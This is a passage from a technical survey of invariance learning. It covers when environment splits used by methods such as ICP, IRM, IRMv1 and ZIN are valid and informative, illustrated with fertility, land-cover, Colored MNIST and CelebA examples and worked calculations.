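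Heinze-Deml, Peters and Meinshausen (2017), in *Invariant Causal Prediction for Nonlinear Models*, make this second assumption part of the definition. They call E an *environmental variable* if it is neither a descendant nor a parent of Y. It then follows that

$$Y \perp E \mid X_{S^*}$$

which means that Y is independent of the environment given its direct causes. This version does not depend on the relation being linear.

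The two rules differ on whether one may split on a cause of Y. Suppose Y = X + U, where U is 0 for half the examples and 1 for the rest. If the analyst splits on U and also uses it as an input, the relation between the inputs and Y is the same in both environments. If the analyst leaves U out of the inputs, the regression of Y on X has an intercept of 0 in one environment and 1 in the other. Analysts usually leave out the variable that defines the environments, so the stricter rule is safer.

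### Continent as an environment for fertility rates

Heinze-Deml and colleagues apply their definition to United Nations fertility data. Y is a country's total fertility rate in a given year. The nine possible causes include infant mortality, under-five mortality, GDP per capita, education spending and the urban share of the population. The environment is the continent, with six categories.

A country's fertility rate does not change which continent it is on, so continent is not a descendant of Y, but it could be a parent. Heinze-Deml and colleagues draw three candidate graphs. In two of them, continent influences fertility at most indirectly, for example through child mortality, so it is a valid environmental variable. In the third, continent influences fertility directly, so the split is invalid.

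"Direct" here means "not through any of the measured inputs". According to one theory of fertility decline, new ideas about family size spread through a population. No variable in the data measures these ideas. If they spread more easily within a continent than between continents, continent affects fertility without going through any of the nine inputs, so it counts as a parent. Heinze-Deml and colleagues acknowledge that their choice is debatable and mention two alternatives: using time instead of place, or giving each continent a constant offset in its fertility rate, which would allow for a simple kind of direct effect.

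Three sets of inputs passed their test:

- under-five mortality alone
- infant mortality, imports and the urban share of the population
- infant mortality, education spending, exports and GDP per capita

No input is in all three sets, so the ordinary procedure identifies no cause. But each set contains one of the two measures of child mortality, which are highly correlated. If continent is a valid environment variable and no important cause is missing, we can conclude with 90% confidence that at least one of the two measures is a cause of fertility.

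The researchers also left out one continent at a time and predicted how fertility in its countries had changed between 1973 and 2008. Intervals that should have contained the true change for at least 80% of countries did so for 88%, compared with 61% for a random forest, a standard prediction method that used all nine inputs. This gives the choice of continent only a little support, because each interval combines the predictions of every accepted set, which makes it wide and so more likely to contain the true change.

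### Condition 1 and how splitting on the label breaks it

Lin and colleagues state a similar requirement for *auxiliary variables*, meaning recorded information, such as date or place, that serves to form environments and not to predict. Let Z be the auxiliary variables, X_v the invariant features, and ρ a function that assigns each example to an environment on the basis of Z. Condition 1 is

$$H(Y\mid X_v,\rho(Z)) = H(Y\mid X_v)\quad\text{for every function }\rho$$

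H(Y | A) is the conditional entropy, the uncertainty about Y that remains when A is known. The condition means that once the invariant features are known, the environment provides no further information about the label.

The condition must hold for every function of Z because Lin and colleagues' method, ZIN, searches those functions for the split that makes the current predictor look least invariant. If any function breaks the condition, the search may find it, and they prove that some other set of features can then score better than the invariant one. A person who chooses one split by hand needs the condition to hold only for that split.

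Their Corollary 1 lists three ways to form environments that violate the condition:

- from the label alone
- from the input and the label together
- freely, example by example, without any rule

In each case the environment can reveal the label. If it does, the uncertainty on the left side falls to zero, while the right side stays positive unless the invariant features fully determine the label. Free assignment can sort examples by label because the method has access to the labels and can put any example in any environment. EIIL, the method that failed on MCOLOR, assigns examples this way.

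Suppose a dataset has 500 examples with label 1 and 500 with label 0, and a feature is present in 400 of the examples with label 1 and 100 of those with label 0. A strict split puts all examples with label 1 in environment A and the rest in B. A loose split puts a random 80% of the examples with label 1 and a random 20% of those with label 0 in A, and the rest in B.

| Share with label 1 | Pooled data | Strict split, A and B | Loose split, A and B |
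| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Feature present | 0.80 | 1 and 0 | 0.94 and 0.50 |
| Feature absent | 0.20 | 1 and 0 | 0.50 and 0.06 |

Under the strict split, the shares are 1 and 0 for every feature, so all features look as unstable as possible. The loose split also makes the feature look unstable. Among examples with the feature, A contains 320 with label 1 and 20 with label 0, while B contains 80 of each. A split can therefore be invalid without copying the label.

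Lin and colleagues tested Condition 1 on simulated data in which the invariant feature predicts the label correctly 80% of the time and the strength of the spurious feature depends on a position on a map. ZIN's accuracy in the worst of four test environments was 77.25% when it formed environments from the position, 58.85% when it used the input and the label, and 25.99% when it used the input alone. A split on the input can carry information about the label even though the input doesn't include the label, because the input includes the spurious feature, which is an effect of the label in these data.

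The same problem affects the method proposed in *A Step Towards the Applicability of Algorithms Based on Invariant Causal Learning* (Guerrero Santillan, 2023). For each input, a decision tree learns to predict the label from that input, and the groups at the ends of its branches become the environments. The tree uses the label only to place its thresholds, so the finished split is a function of one input. By the rule of Peters and colleagues, the split is valid exactly when that input is not a descendant of Y. In three small simulations, at most 4% of the causes the method named were false. But Guerrero Santillan writes that the method cannot find the direction of a causal relation, which one would need to know to judge whether the split is valid.

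### Location and climate in a land-cover task

Lin and colleagues also compared two auxiliary variables on real data. The task was to recognize six types of land cover, such as grassland, from a series of satellite readings. They trained on places outside Africa and tested both there and in Africa. ZIN formed its environments either from six climate variables or from latitude and longitude. The figures are accuracies in percent:

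| Method | Outside Africa | Africa |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ERM | 75.92 | 58.31 |
| ERM with climate as an extra input | 76.58 | 54.78 |
| EIIL | 72.61 | 64.79 |
| ZIN, environments from climate | 72.56 | 62.50 |
| ZIN, environments from location | 72.18 | 66.06 |

Location did better than climate in Africa by about 3.6 points. Lin and colleagues use Condition 1 to explain this, arguing that the climate variables contain information about the land cover itself. This is plausible, since rainfall and temperature affect what grows in a place. The second row of the table also fits this explanation, because adding climate to the inputs slightly improved accuracy outside Africa.

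However, this explanation is incomplete. A place's location largely determines its climate, so a flexible enough function of location could reproduce almost any split by climate. If climate violates Condition 1, location should too. Perhaps ZIN did not find the harmful splits because it used a small network and, by default, only two environments. The explanation also doesn't easily account for EIIL, which violates Condition 1 by construction yet beat the version of ZIN that used climate. Lin and colleagues suspect that EIIL's first stage happened to learn the spurious features, as the method requires. The result comes from one task, with no reported spread across repeated runs, so it is only mild evidence that Condition 1 explains the ranking.

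### Effects of the label and selection

Time order can often rule out that a splitting variable is an effect of the label, because effects come later. A patient's year of birth cannot be an effect of a diagnosis, but the ward can be if doctors choose it after the diagnosis. A variable that comes before the label could still be a cause of it, so the analyst also has to check whether it affects the label by any route that does not go through the inputs.

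Selection can make even an ordinary variable such as "hospital" invalid. Suppose a disease affects 40% of people with a risk factor and 10% of people without that risk factor, and the two groups are equally large. A general practice sees a cross-section of this population. A specialist clinic accepts only people who have the risk factor, the disease or both.

| Share with the disease | General practice | Specialist clinic |
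| --- | --- | --- |
| Risk factor present | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Risk factor absent | 0.10 | 1.00 |

The clinic sees only people who have the risk factor or the disease, so everyone there without the risk factor has the disease. The risk factor is a true cause of the disease, but the relation between them changes sign between the two environments, so an invariance method would discard it. Being a patient of the clinic is a common effect of the risk factor and the disease, and therefore a descendant of the label. The same variable could be valid if patients went to whichever hospital was nearest, so the analyst has to know how people came to be in each environment.

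The whole data set may also have been filtered. Suppose it contains only comments that users reported. Users of one site report even mildly rude comments, while users of the other report only the worst. Whether a comment was reported then depends on both its site and its toxicity. Among the reported comments, the site therefore helps predict toxicity, even if it doesn't among all comments.

### Sources that define the label differently

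The same label may also mean different things in different sources. If moderators of one website call all profanity toxic and moderators of another call only attacks on people toxic, the labeling rule differs between the environments. A feature of the text will then have the same relation to both labels only by coincidence.

Peters and colleagues show that if an environment acts directly on Y, no set of inputs should pass the test used in invariant causal prediction, so the method returns no causes rather than wrong ones. Their argument assumes *faithfulness*, meaning that variables connected in the graph do not end up independent because several influences happen to cancel. IRM, by contrast, returns a predictor at any finite penalty weight, and nothing in its output indicates that the split was invalid.

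Peters and colleagues propose a weaker test for cases where the label's mechanism changed in only a few environments. The analyst assumes that it changed in at most V environments, without saying which. A set of inputs passes if it is invariant across the environments that remain after leaving out some choice of V. With ten websites and V = 1, this takes ten tests for each set. Wrong sets also pass more easily, because they need to be invariant in only nine of the ten websites.

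A difference in random error between sources may matter less, depending on the method and the label. IRM compares only averages, so it tolerates a source with noisier measurements of a quantity such as blood pressure. It loses this tolerance when the label is yes-or-no, because the average is then the probability of "yes", which labeling errors change. If annotators mislabel 5% of comments on one site and 20% on another, this probability differs between the sites for almost every feature.

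### Label shift in anti-causal tasks

In a *causal task* the input causes the label, and in an *anti-causal task* the label causes the input. A disease causes symptoms, so diagnosing it from symptoms is anti-causal. In anti-causal tasks, the distribution of the input given the label usually stays the same. The disease produces the same symptoms everywhere, but the share of people who are ill may differ between hospitals. Researchers call this *label shift*.

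The loose split above is a case of label shift. Label 1 makes up 80% of environment A and 20% of environment B, but in both environments the feature is present in 80% of examples with label 1 and 20% of those with label 0. The link from label to feature is therefore unchanged. Yet the probability of label 1 given the feature falls from 0.94 in A to 0.50 in B, so an invariance method based on this probability would discard the feature, even though it is a good symptom of the label.

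Weighting the examples so that both labels count equally in each environment fixes this, returning the probabilities to 0.80 and 0.20 in both A and B. But when X causes Y, the same weighting can make an invariant relation unstable. Suppose the probability of label 1 is 0.8 when X is present and 0.2 when it is absent, and that X is present in 80% of examples in the first environment and 20% in the second. The relation is invariant, and the share of label 1 differs (68% and 32%) only because X is more common in the first environment. After weighting, the probability of label 1 when X is present becomes 0.65 in the first environment and 0.89 in the second.

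An analyst who sees different class shares therefore has to know the causal direction before correcting for them. This can be difficult, particularly for text, where the direction varies by task. The land-cover task is also anti-causal, since the vegetation determines the satellite readings. Regions surely differ in how much grassland they have, which is another reason to doubt that location satisfied Condition 1.

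### What invariance identifies

Suppose that a split is valid. It is tempting to conclude that whatever passes the invariance test is the set of causes. Patel (2026), in *What Environment Invariance Identifies*, shows that this is not quite right. Take three inputs: a direct cause C of the label, an effect D, and a bystander N that is neither. If {C} is invariant, so is {C, N}, because N adds no information about Y once C is known. Patel's Theorem 10 describes all the sets that pass. With PA(Y) for the direct causes of Y and DE(Y) for its descendants, they are

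$$\{\,S:\ \mathrm{PA}(Y)\subseteq S,\ \ S\cap \mathrm{DE}(Y)=\emptyset\,\}$$

In words, a set passes if it contains every direct cause and no effect. The direct causes are therefore the smallest invariant set, not the only one. The theorem needs three assumptions, and each excludes a different error:

| Assumption | What must hold | Error it excludes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Modularity | Y arises from its direct causes in the same way in every environment | Rejecting the true causes |
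| Descendant activation | Every set that contains an effect of Y has a different relation to Y in at least two environments | Accepting a set with an effect in it |
| Parent activation | Every set that lacks a direct cause has a different relation to Y in at least two environments | Accepting an incomplete set of causes |

Only modularity concerns validity, and it is all that invariant causal prediction needs for its guarantee against false causes. The other two assumptions require the environments to differ in the right ways. They come close to restating the conclusion, and Patel acknowledges not deriving the conclusion from weaker conditions on the graph. The theorem is still useful for diagnosis. If modularity holds but a method keeps an effect of the label, the environments did not vary the link between the label and that effect.

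Patel tested these predictions on eight simulated models, each with eight inputs, three of them direct causes. With 1,000 examples, the test always accepted the true causes, both by themselves and with any one bystander added, and it rejected every incomplete set and every effect tested alone. In another simulation, Patel made parent activation fail. The cautious version of the method, which reports only inputs common to all accepted sets, then returned almost nothing rather than a wrong answer. Its score for overlap with the true causes, where 1 is perfect, fell from 0.41 to 0.03.

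Parent activation can fail in ordinary situations. If Y levels off at high values of one cause, an environment that raises that cause can hide the influence of all the other causes. Patel notes that nobody can check from data whether such cancellations occur.

### Is the argument circular?

Invariance learning is supposed to find stable or causal relations without a causal graph, but defining the environments already requires causal assumptions. For example, using continent to define them requires assuming that continent does not directly affect fertility. A critic could argue that the method only returns the causal knowledge put into it.

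This is partly true, but the method needs much less than the full graph. The fertility example has eleven variables: nine inputs, the fertility rate and the continent. A full graph requires a decision about each of their 55 pairs. Nearly all of these decisions are irrelevant to the split, such as whether GDP affects education spending or the reverse. Since nothing in the data can change a country's continent, the only arrow in doubt is the one from continent to fertility.

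That count makes the task look easier than it is, because it is hard to be sure of the things the analyst has to know. To leave out the arrow, the analyst must assume that every unmeasured cause of fertility, including religion, law and access to contraception, differs between continents only in ways that the nine inputs capture.

It would help if the data could confirm that a split is valid. They cannot, as three simple graphs with one feature X₁ and a splitting variable Z show:

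| Graph | Role of X₁ | Is a split on Z valid? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Z → X₁ → Y | Cause of Y | Yes |
| Z ← X₁ → Y | Cause of Y | Yes |
| Z ← X₁ ← Y | Effect of Y | No, Z is a descendant of Y |

In all three graphs, Y is independent of Z given X₁, so X₁ passes the invariance test. Any data set that one of these graphs can produce could also come from the other two. If Z is a date of birth and Y a diagnosis, we can rule out the last graph, but only because we already know that birth comes before diagnosis.

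Data can sometimes count against a split: if no set of inputs passes the invariance test, something is wrong, and one possible reason is that the environment directly affects the label. The harm from an undetected mistake depends on its kind. Peters and colleagues prove that if faithfulness holds and no other variable in the graph influences the environment, invariant causal prediction returns only direct or indirect causes of Y, even with hidden variables. An analyst who wrongly believes that continent has no direct effect on fertility may therefore miss causes or name indirect ones, but should not mistake an effect for a cause. A split on a consequence of the label has no such protection, which is a good reason to prefer variables that nothing else in the data could have caused.

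Even a negative result is hard to interpret, because the tests are unreliable. Patel applied several to the true causes in simulations, where a correct test would reject them 5% of the time. One plausible design rejected them in 49% of runs with linear relations, and an established test did so in every run. The best design still had error rates between 6% and 9%. The tests are least reliable when the environments differ strongly, because their inputs then hardly overlap and there are few comparable examples. If no set of variables passes, the split may be invalid, a variable may be missing, or the test may be wrong.

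## Informative splits: how environments must differ

A valid split can still be useless, for example if it divides the data randomly in half. A split is *informative* if every relation we want to discard changes across it. Researchers often call the features behind these relations *shortcuts*.

### A shortcut that never changes

Lin and colleagues state this requirement as Condition 2. For every spurious feature X_s^k, there must be a function ρ of the auxiliary variables Z and a constant C > 0 such that

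$$H(Y\mid X_s^k)-H(Y\mid X_s^k,\rho(Z))\;\ge\; C$$

In words, there must be some split for which the environment provides information about the label beyond what the spurious feature provides. The suitable split may differ between features, because ZIN searches for one during training. An analyst who fixes a single split needs one that exposes every shortcut. In the example with two websites, only the four-way split exposed both grammar errors and the insult.

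ZIN minimizes the ordinary loss plus λ times a penalty. The penalty is the amount by which the loss would fall if each environment had its own classifier on the same features. For Colored MNIST, where shape is right 75% of the time and colour 80% and 90%, we can compute both terms in bits (a coin flip has a loss of 1 bit):

| Features used | Loss | Penalty, before multiplying by λ |
| --- | --- | --- |
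| Shape | 0.811 | 0 |
| Colour | 0.610 | 0.0144 |
| Both | 0.511 | 0.0123 |

Shape alone has the lowest total once λ exceeds about 24, which is the difference in loss (0.300) divided by the penalty (0.0123). If colour were right 84% of the time in one environment and 86% in the other, the penalty would shrink to about 0.0005 and λ would have to exceed 620. If colour were right 85% of the time in both, the penalty would be zero and shape alone would not have the lowest total at any λ.

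The last case illustrates Lin and colleagues' Proposition 2. If a spurious feature is stable under every available split, then some set of features other than the invariant ones scores better, because adding the stable feature improves the predictions without incurring a penalty. The proof requires that each feature has some information about the label that the others lack, and that combining stable features gives a stable set.

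Making λ very large does not compensate for weak variation, because the guarantee for ZIN also sets an upper limit on λ. This limit falls as the error of the fitted classifiers grows. Weaker variation therefore requires more accurate classifiers, and usually more data.

Lin and colleagues ran a simulation that shows the effect. The invariant feature agrees with the label 80% of the time. The spurious feature agrees with it 99.9% of the time in the first half of the period and less often in the second half. The table gives the accuracy, in percent, in the worst of four test environments:

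| Spurious feature in the second half | ERM | IRM with the true environments |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 70% | 25.8 | 75.7 |
| 80% | 15.1 | 73.4 |
| 90% | 7.6 | 65.3 |

IRM loses about ten points as the two halves become more alike. Some of this loss may occur because the spurious feature also becomes a better predictor on average from row to row.

### When too few variables were disturbed

A recent example shows how easily a wrong set of inputs can pass. Zhang, Mazumder and Taeb (2026), in *Convex Mixed-Integer Programming for Invariant Predictions from Multi-Environment Data*, consider a linear model in which X₁ and X₃ cause Y, X₂ causes X₃, and Y causes X₄. There are three environments: one without intervention, one with an intervention on X₁, and one with an intervention on X₂. They call a set of inputs invariant if its regression has the same coefficients and the same mean squared error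 everywhere. If every coefficient and every noise variance is 1, their formulas give these results:

| Inputs | Invariant? | Mean squared error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| X₁ and X₃ (the causes) | Yes | 1 |
| X₁ and X₂ | Yes | 2 |
| X₁, X₃ and X₄ | Yes | 0.5 |
| X₄ | No | Varies |

X₂ is not a direct cause of Y, but it can replace X₃ because the link between them is the same in all three environments. An intervention on that link would make the pair X₁ and X₂ fail. Including X₄ is a worse error because X₄ is an effect of Y. X₄ fails alone because the variance of Y changes, but it passes together with the two causes because nobody intervened on the link from Y to X₄. A method that picks the most accurate invariant set will therefore include X₄, as expected from Proposition 2.

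Six sets pass in total. Only X₁ belongs to all of them, so invariant causal prediction would return X₁ alone, which is a true cause but not the only one.

Environments can also differ in a way that a particular test does not detect. In another example by Zhang and colleagues, Y is X₁ plus noise, and X₂ is a noisy copy of X₁. The variances of X₁ and of the copying noise are 1 and 4 in the first environment, and 4 and 1 in the second. Regressing Y on X₂ gives a coefficient of 0.2 in the first environment and 0.8 in the second. But a single regression on the pooled data gives a coefficient of 0.5, and its residuals have the same distribution in both environments. The faster test of Peters and colleagues compares only these residuals across environments, so it accepts X₂.

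### How many environments linear IRM needs

If there are many spurious features, each environment can expose only some of their combinations. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, worked out how many environments are needed in a simple model. The label y is +1 or −1. The invariant features are normally distributed around y·μ_c, with the same μ_c in every environment. The d_e spurious features are normally distributed around y·μ_e, where μ_e differs between environments. The predictor is linear, and each of the E environments has unlimited data.

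Under these assumptions, and apart from degenerate cases, the best predictor that uses only invariant features is the solution of IRM if and only if

$$E > d_e$$

With fewer environments, some predictor that uses spurious features satisfies IRM's constraint and has a lower loss.

The proof constructs such a predictor, and an example with two spurious features shows how. Both features have variance 1, and their means are (2, 1) times the label y in the first environment and (1, 2) times y in the second. Each feature's relation to the label changes between environments, but their sum has mean 3y and variance 2 in both, so the best weight for it is the same. A predictor that uses only the sum therefore satisfies the constraint. It is right 98% of the time, compared with 84% for a predictor that uses an invariant feature with mean y and variance 1. If the signs of the spurious means are reversed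 in a new environment, the sum is right only 2% of the time. A third training environment with means (1, 1) times y would have revealed the problem, because the sum would have mean 2y there and need a different weight.

Arjovsky and colleagues had already given a sufficient number of environments, which is somewhat higher than the number Rosenfeld and colleagues require. For 5 invariant and 10 spurious features, the two numbers are about 13 and 11. Both grow with the number of spurious features, which nobody knows for photographs or text. Rosenfeld and colleagues expect most complex data to have many more spurious features than environments. Colored MNIST is an easy case by this count because it has two environments and only one spurious feature.

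For non-linear predictors, the number of training environments no longer guarantees invariance. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that ignores the spurious features where the training data are dense and behaves like ERM everywhere else. Its IRM penalty is exponentially small in d_e, so the predictor looks almost perfectly invariant when d_e is large. In a test environment far enough from all the training environments, it gives the same answer as ERM on nearly every example. The construction proves that such a predictor exists but not that ordinary training would find it. Even so, a low penalty on the training environments is weak evidence of invariance in distant ones.

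### Differences must point in every direction

Counting environments is not enough, because several of them may differ in the same way. Zhou and colleagues measure the differences in two ways. Their separation γ is based on the average value of each spurious feature, given the invariant features. It records how far the environments differ on the feature where they differ most. If each environment e simply shifts the spurious features by a vector μ^(e), then

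$$\gamma=\max_{e,e'}\ \max_j\ \big|\mu^{(e)}_j-\mu^{(e')}_j\big|$$

The formula also holds in the model for which they prove their main results, where the spurious features equal μ^(e)Y plus noise, and μ^(e) describes how strongly each feature depends on the label.

Since γ depends on one feature at a time, it can miss combinations of features. The environment-difference matrix F covers these by adding up the differences between all pairs of environments:

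$$F=\sum_{e<e'}\big(\mu^{(e)}-\mu^{(e')}\big)\big(\mu^{(e)}-\mu^{(e')}\big)^{\top}$$

Each eigenvalue of F is the total squared difference between environments along one direction. If the smallest eigenvalue is zero, some combination of spurious features has the same link to the label in every environment.

Two sets of three environments, each with two spurious features, show why both measures are needed:

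| Vectors μ for the three environments | γ | F | Eigenvalues of F |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0, 0), (2, 2), (4, 4) | 4 | rows (24, 24) and (24, 24) | 48 and 0 |
| (0, 0), (2, 2), (0, 2) | 2 | rows (8, 4) and (4, 8) | 12 and 4 |

The first set has twice the separation, but its environments all lie on one line, so the difference between the two features, X₁ − X₂, has the same relation to the label in all three environments. The second set has a smaller γ, but every direction's relation to the label changes across its environments.

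In the first set, the unexposed direction X₁ − X₂ happens to be harmless because it is unrelated to the label. But F depends only on differences between environments, so if we add (1, 0) to all three vectors, giving (1, 0), (3, 2) and (5, 4), γ and F stay the same. Now X₁ − X₂ equals the label plus noise in every environment, so it is a stable shortcut that an invariance method will keep. Having three environments for two spurious features satisfies E > d_e, but this is one of the degenerate cases that the theorem excludes.

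With E environments, F can have at most E − 1 non-zero eigenvalues. Exposing every direction therefore takes at least one more environment than there are spurious dimensions, the same number that Rosenfeld and colleagues found. *Bayesian Environment Invariant Regression* gives a related sufficient condition for distinguishing the invariant set from a larger set that contains it. The squared strength of each added feature's link to the label, divided by that feature's noise variance, is summed over the added features, and this sum must differ between at least two environments. For the vectors (2, 1) and (1, 2) with unit noise, the sum is 5 in both, so this condition gives no guarantee there either.

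### How much data a small difference costs

Environments that differ only slightly can still be informative in principle, but the method then needs more data. Let d be the number of input dimensions and k the number of invariant ones. Zhou and colleagues prove that the critical number of examples per environment is proportional to

$$n^*\;\propto\;\frac{k\,(d-k)}{|\mathcal E|\,\gamma^2}$$

where |𝓔| is the number of environments. With fewer than half of n* examples, every estimator of the invariant directions has a substantial error in the worst case. Above twice n*, some estimator's squared error falls in proportion to 1/(n|𝓔|γ²). Halving the separation therefore quadruples the data required. The penalty in the Colored MNIST calculation follows the same rule: reducing the gap in colour accuracy from 10 points to 2 made it about 25 times smaller.

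The formula assumes that the smallest eigenvalue of F is at least some fixed multiple of γ². Without this assumption, it can be badly wrong. For example, according to the formula, the first set of vectors in the table would need a quarter as much data as the second, but no amount of data identifies the invariant direction in the first set.

Zhou and colleagues ran simulations with 4 environments and 20 features, 4 of them invariant, and measured the share of the invariant features that a method found. Raising γ from 0.1 to 0.6 increased this share from 20%, the level expected from random choice, to 100%. Separately, using ten times as much data increased it from 70% to 100%. Four environments are far fewer than the 17 needed to expose every direction among 16 spurious dimensions, but the task was easier than the theorem's because the method only had to choose among given features, not consider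 all their combinations.

Zhou and colleagues also prove that informative environments may not be enough for a practical algorithm. In their construction, a combination of a few features, hidden among many others, predicts the label. Another feature is spurious, and its link to the label differs between environments. Two environments suffice. An exhaustive search finds the hidden combination from a moderate number of examples, but any fast algorithm that did so would also solve a sparse-recovery problem. Zhou and colleagues assume this problem is hard and do not derive its hardness from established results. The hard part of the construction is finding the useful combination, since a simple comparison of covariances reveals the spurious feature. Some failures may therefore not be due to the choice of environments, but the theorem is little evidence of how hard it usually is to remove spurious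 features.

### Two environments that mislead IRMv1

IRMv1, the practical version of IRM, can fail even when the environments contain enough information. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) shows this on a version of Colored MNIST with two inputs, shape x₁ and colour x₂. The label y and both inputs are each +1 or −1. Shape disagrees with the label with probability α, and colour with probability β. In the failing case, α is 0.1 in both training environments, and β is 0.2 in one and 0.25 in the other.

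Take a predictor w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ with squared loss, and write a = 1 − 2α and b = 1 − 2β. Here a is 0.8, and b is 0.6 or 0.5. The IRMv1 penalty is zero if, in each environment,

$$w_1^2+w_2^2+2w_1w_2\,ab \;=\; w_1a+w_2b$$

Subtracting one environment's equation from the other's leaves 2a·w₁w₂ = w₂, which has two kinds of solution:

- If w₂ = 0, then w₁ is 0 or a. The second value gives the intended rule, 0.8x₁.
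- If w₂ ≠ 0, then w₁ = 1/(2a) = 0.625 and w₂ = ±√(1/2 − 1/(4a²)) = ±0.331.

The rule 0.625x₁ + 0.331x₂ uses colour, yet its penalty is zero. Since b does not appear in the solution, the penalty stays zero in every environment with α = 0.1, however colour behaves there. The choice between the two rules then depends on the training loss, which favours the wrong one:

| Predictor | Loss at β = 0.2 | Loss at β = 0.25 | Loss in a test with β = 0.9 |
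| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shape only, 0.8x₁ | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRMv1 with a very large λ | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| ERM | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |

IRMv1 does worse than ERM in the test environment because it checks only whether multiplying all predictions by a single number would help. When shape and colour are both +1, the rule predicts 0.96, but the average label is 0.95 in the first environment and 0.93 in the second. When shape is +1 and colour is −1, it predicts 0.29, but the averages are 0.38 and 0.50. In both environments, the first prediction is too high and the second too low, and these errors cancel exactly in the quantity IRMv1 checks. The original form of IRM rejects this rule because it allows any function of the features as a classifier.

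Adding one very different environment can help more than adding any number of environments similar to the first two. Kamath and colleagues show that IRMv1 makes the same choice with any number of environments, as long as colour is wrong less than 28% of the time in each. IRMv1 selects the shape rule only if the average of β over the training environments is between about 0.29 and 0.71. Adding a single environment in which colour is useless (β = 0.5) would raise the average to 0.32, which is within that range.

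The failure is milder than it looks from the losses, because the three predictors differ only in confidence. All three give shape more weight than colour, so they assign the same labels and are right 90% of the time in every environment. The extra solutions exist only if α is below 0.146 or above 0.854, so the original Colored MNIST, with α = 0.25, does not have this problem. When Kamath and colleagues trained neural networks on images, IRMv1 clearly beat ERM in the original setting and did about as well as ERM in the failing one.

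They also study when an invariance found in training extends to new environments. If the environments lie on a curve described by a very smooth (analytic) function, and the inputs and labels take finitely many values, almost any two environments are enough for an invariance found by the original form of IRM to extend to the rest. If the function is merely continuous, even infinitely many may not be enough. In their counterexample, shape predicts the wrong label 10% of the time along the first quarter of the curve, while colour's reliability varies. After that, colour's reliability stays fixed and shape becomes steadily less reliable, which cannot be predicted from first-quarter data alone.

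### Measuring diversity before training

In practice nobody knows the vectors μ. Zhou and colleagues therefore propose a measure based on correlations. Let ρ̂_j^(e) be the correlation between feature j and the label in environment e. Then

$$\hat\gamma=\operatorname{median}_j\Big(\max_e\hat\rho_j^{(e)}-\min_e\hat\rho_j^{(e)}\Big)$$

For images, they first train a network with ERM and apply the formula to the features in its second-to-last layer. If the resulting measure is small, they recommend collecting more varied environments before collecting more examples. The features have to come from ERM. During IRM training on Colored MNIST, the measure fell from 0.040 to 0.011 while test accuracy rose, because the network was suppressing colour.

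They tested the measure on Colored MNIST, on Waterbirds and on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs in which they predicted blond hair with the person's sex as the shortcut. Accuracies are for the worst group, in percent:

| Data set and setting | γ̂ | ERM | IRM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Colored MNIST, low diversity | 0.12 | 54 | 61 |
| Colored MNIST, high diversity | 0.45 | 76 | 84 |
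| CelebA, low diversity | 0.18 | 76 | 82 |
| CelebA, high diversity | 0.38 | 89 | 90 |
| Waterbirds, low diversity | 0.22 | 68 | 74 |
| Waterbirds, high diversity | 0.42 | 84 | 86 |

Accuracy rises with γ̂ on all three data sets, but this is weak support for the theory because ERM, which ignores the environments, gains about as much as IRM or more. For CelebA and Waterbirds, "high diversity" means that the bias shared by the environments was reduced from 0.9 to 0, so the training data contained less of a shortcut. IRM's lead over ERM shrinks on both data sets. On Colored MNIST, the low setting has γ = 0, so the environments do not differ and there is no changing relation for the penalty to act on. IRM still leads by 7 points there, so that lead must come from something other than differences between the environments.

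The median is also a poor match for Condition 2, which concerns every shortcut. If nine features vary widely and a tenth, a shortcut, does not vary, γ̂ is high and the method still keeps the shortcut. Looking at the range of each feature separately is safer, and Zhou and colleagues also suggest this. A predictive feature with a range near zero is either one to keep or an unexposed shortcut, and the two cannot be told apart from the correlations.

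### The tension with validity

Using sources that differ more can expose more shortcuts, but such sources are also more likely to differ in the relation one wants to keep. Two hospitals in one city may use different scanners but the same diagnostic criteria, while hospitals in two countries may differ in both.

The ZIN objective can be used to quantify this conflict. Suppose a shortcut is right 85% of the time on average, the feature to keep is right 75% of the time, and three splits of the data are available. All figures are invented. The last column gives the values of λ for which using only the feature to keep gives the lowest total.

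| Split | Shortcut is right | Feature to keep is right | Suitable λ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two similar sources | 84% and 86% | 75% and 75% | Above 620 |
| Two moderately different sources | 80% and 90% | 74% and 76% | 27 to 490 |
| Two very different sources | 75% and 95% | 65% and 85% | None |

λ must be large enough to rule out the shortcut, but if it is too large, the penalty for even a slight change in the feature to keep outweighs that feature's benefit, and the best predictor ignores the input. The third split exposes the shortcut most clearly, but it is the only one of the three for which no λ works, because λ would have to be above 9.3 to rule out the shortcut and below 4.8 to retain the other feature.

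The first split can also fail, because no relation is exactly constant in a finite sample. Kamath and colleagues took three environments in which shape predicts the label wrongly 25% of the time and colour does so 10%, 20% and 30% of the time. To imitate sampling error, they then changed the shape figures to 24.5%, 25.5% and 25.1%, and the colour figures by similar amounts. IRM learns the shape rule with the original figures. After the change, only the predictor that always outputs 0 satisfies a strict constraint, and IRMv1 switches to it abruptly as λ increases.

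Lin and colleagues advise using as much auxiliary information as Condition 1 allows. In their CelebA experiment, the task was to recognize smiling, and the shortcut was again the person's sex. ZIN formed environments from other annotations of the photographs. Its accuracy in the worst test environment was 47.6% with one annotation, the same as ERM, and rose to 63.5% with four and 67.3% with seven. IRM reached 75.0% with environments based on sex itself. One of the seven annotations was "high cheekbones". Smiling lifts the cheeks, so this annotation is probably in part an effect of the label, which Condition 1 forbids. If so, the benefit of the added variety outweighed the harm from a mild violation. In the land-cover task, where using climate gave worse results than using location, the harm from the violation may have been greater than the benefit.

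Zhou and colleagues advise looking for more diverse environments, but they don't account for this drawback because their model assumes that the relation between the invariant features and the label is the same in every environment. An analyst cannot assume that about a new source and has to ask what the difference between the sources affects. For example, if a hospital has two makes of scanner and assigns patients to whichever is free, the make can greatly change how an image looks without affecting the diagnosis.

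## Inferring environments when none are labelled

Data sets often don't record where their examples came from. Clinical data sets, for example, often lack reliable notes on scanner or site, so *Why Invariance is Not Enough for Biomedical Domain Generalization* (2026) treats all environment labels as missing. Several methods try to split the pooled data into useful environments. The impossibility theorem of Lin and colleagues implies that none of them can work on all data, so each needs an assumption in place of the missing causal knowledge.

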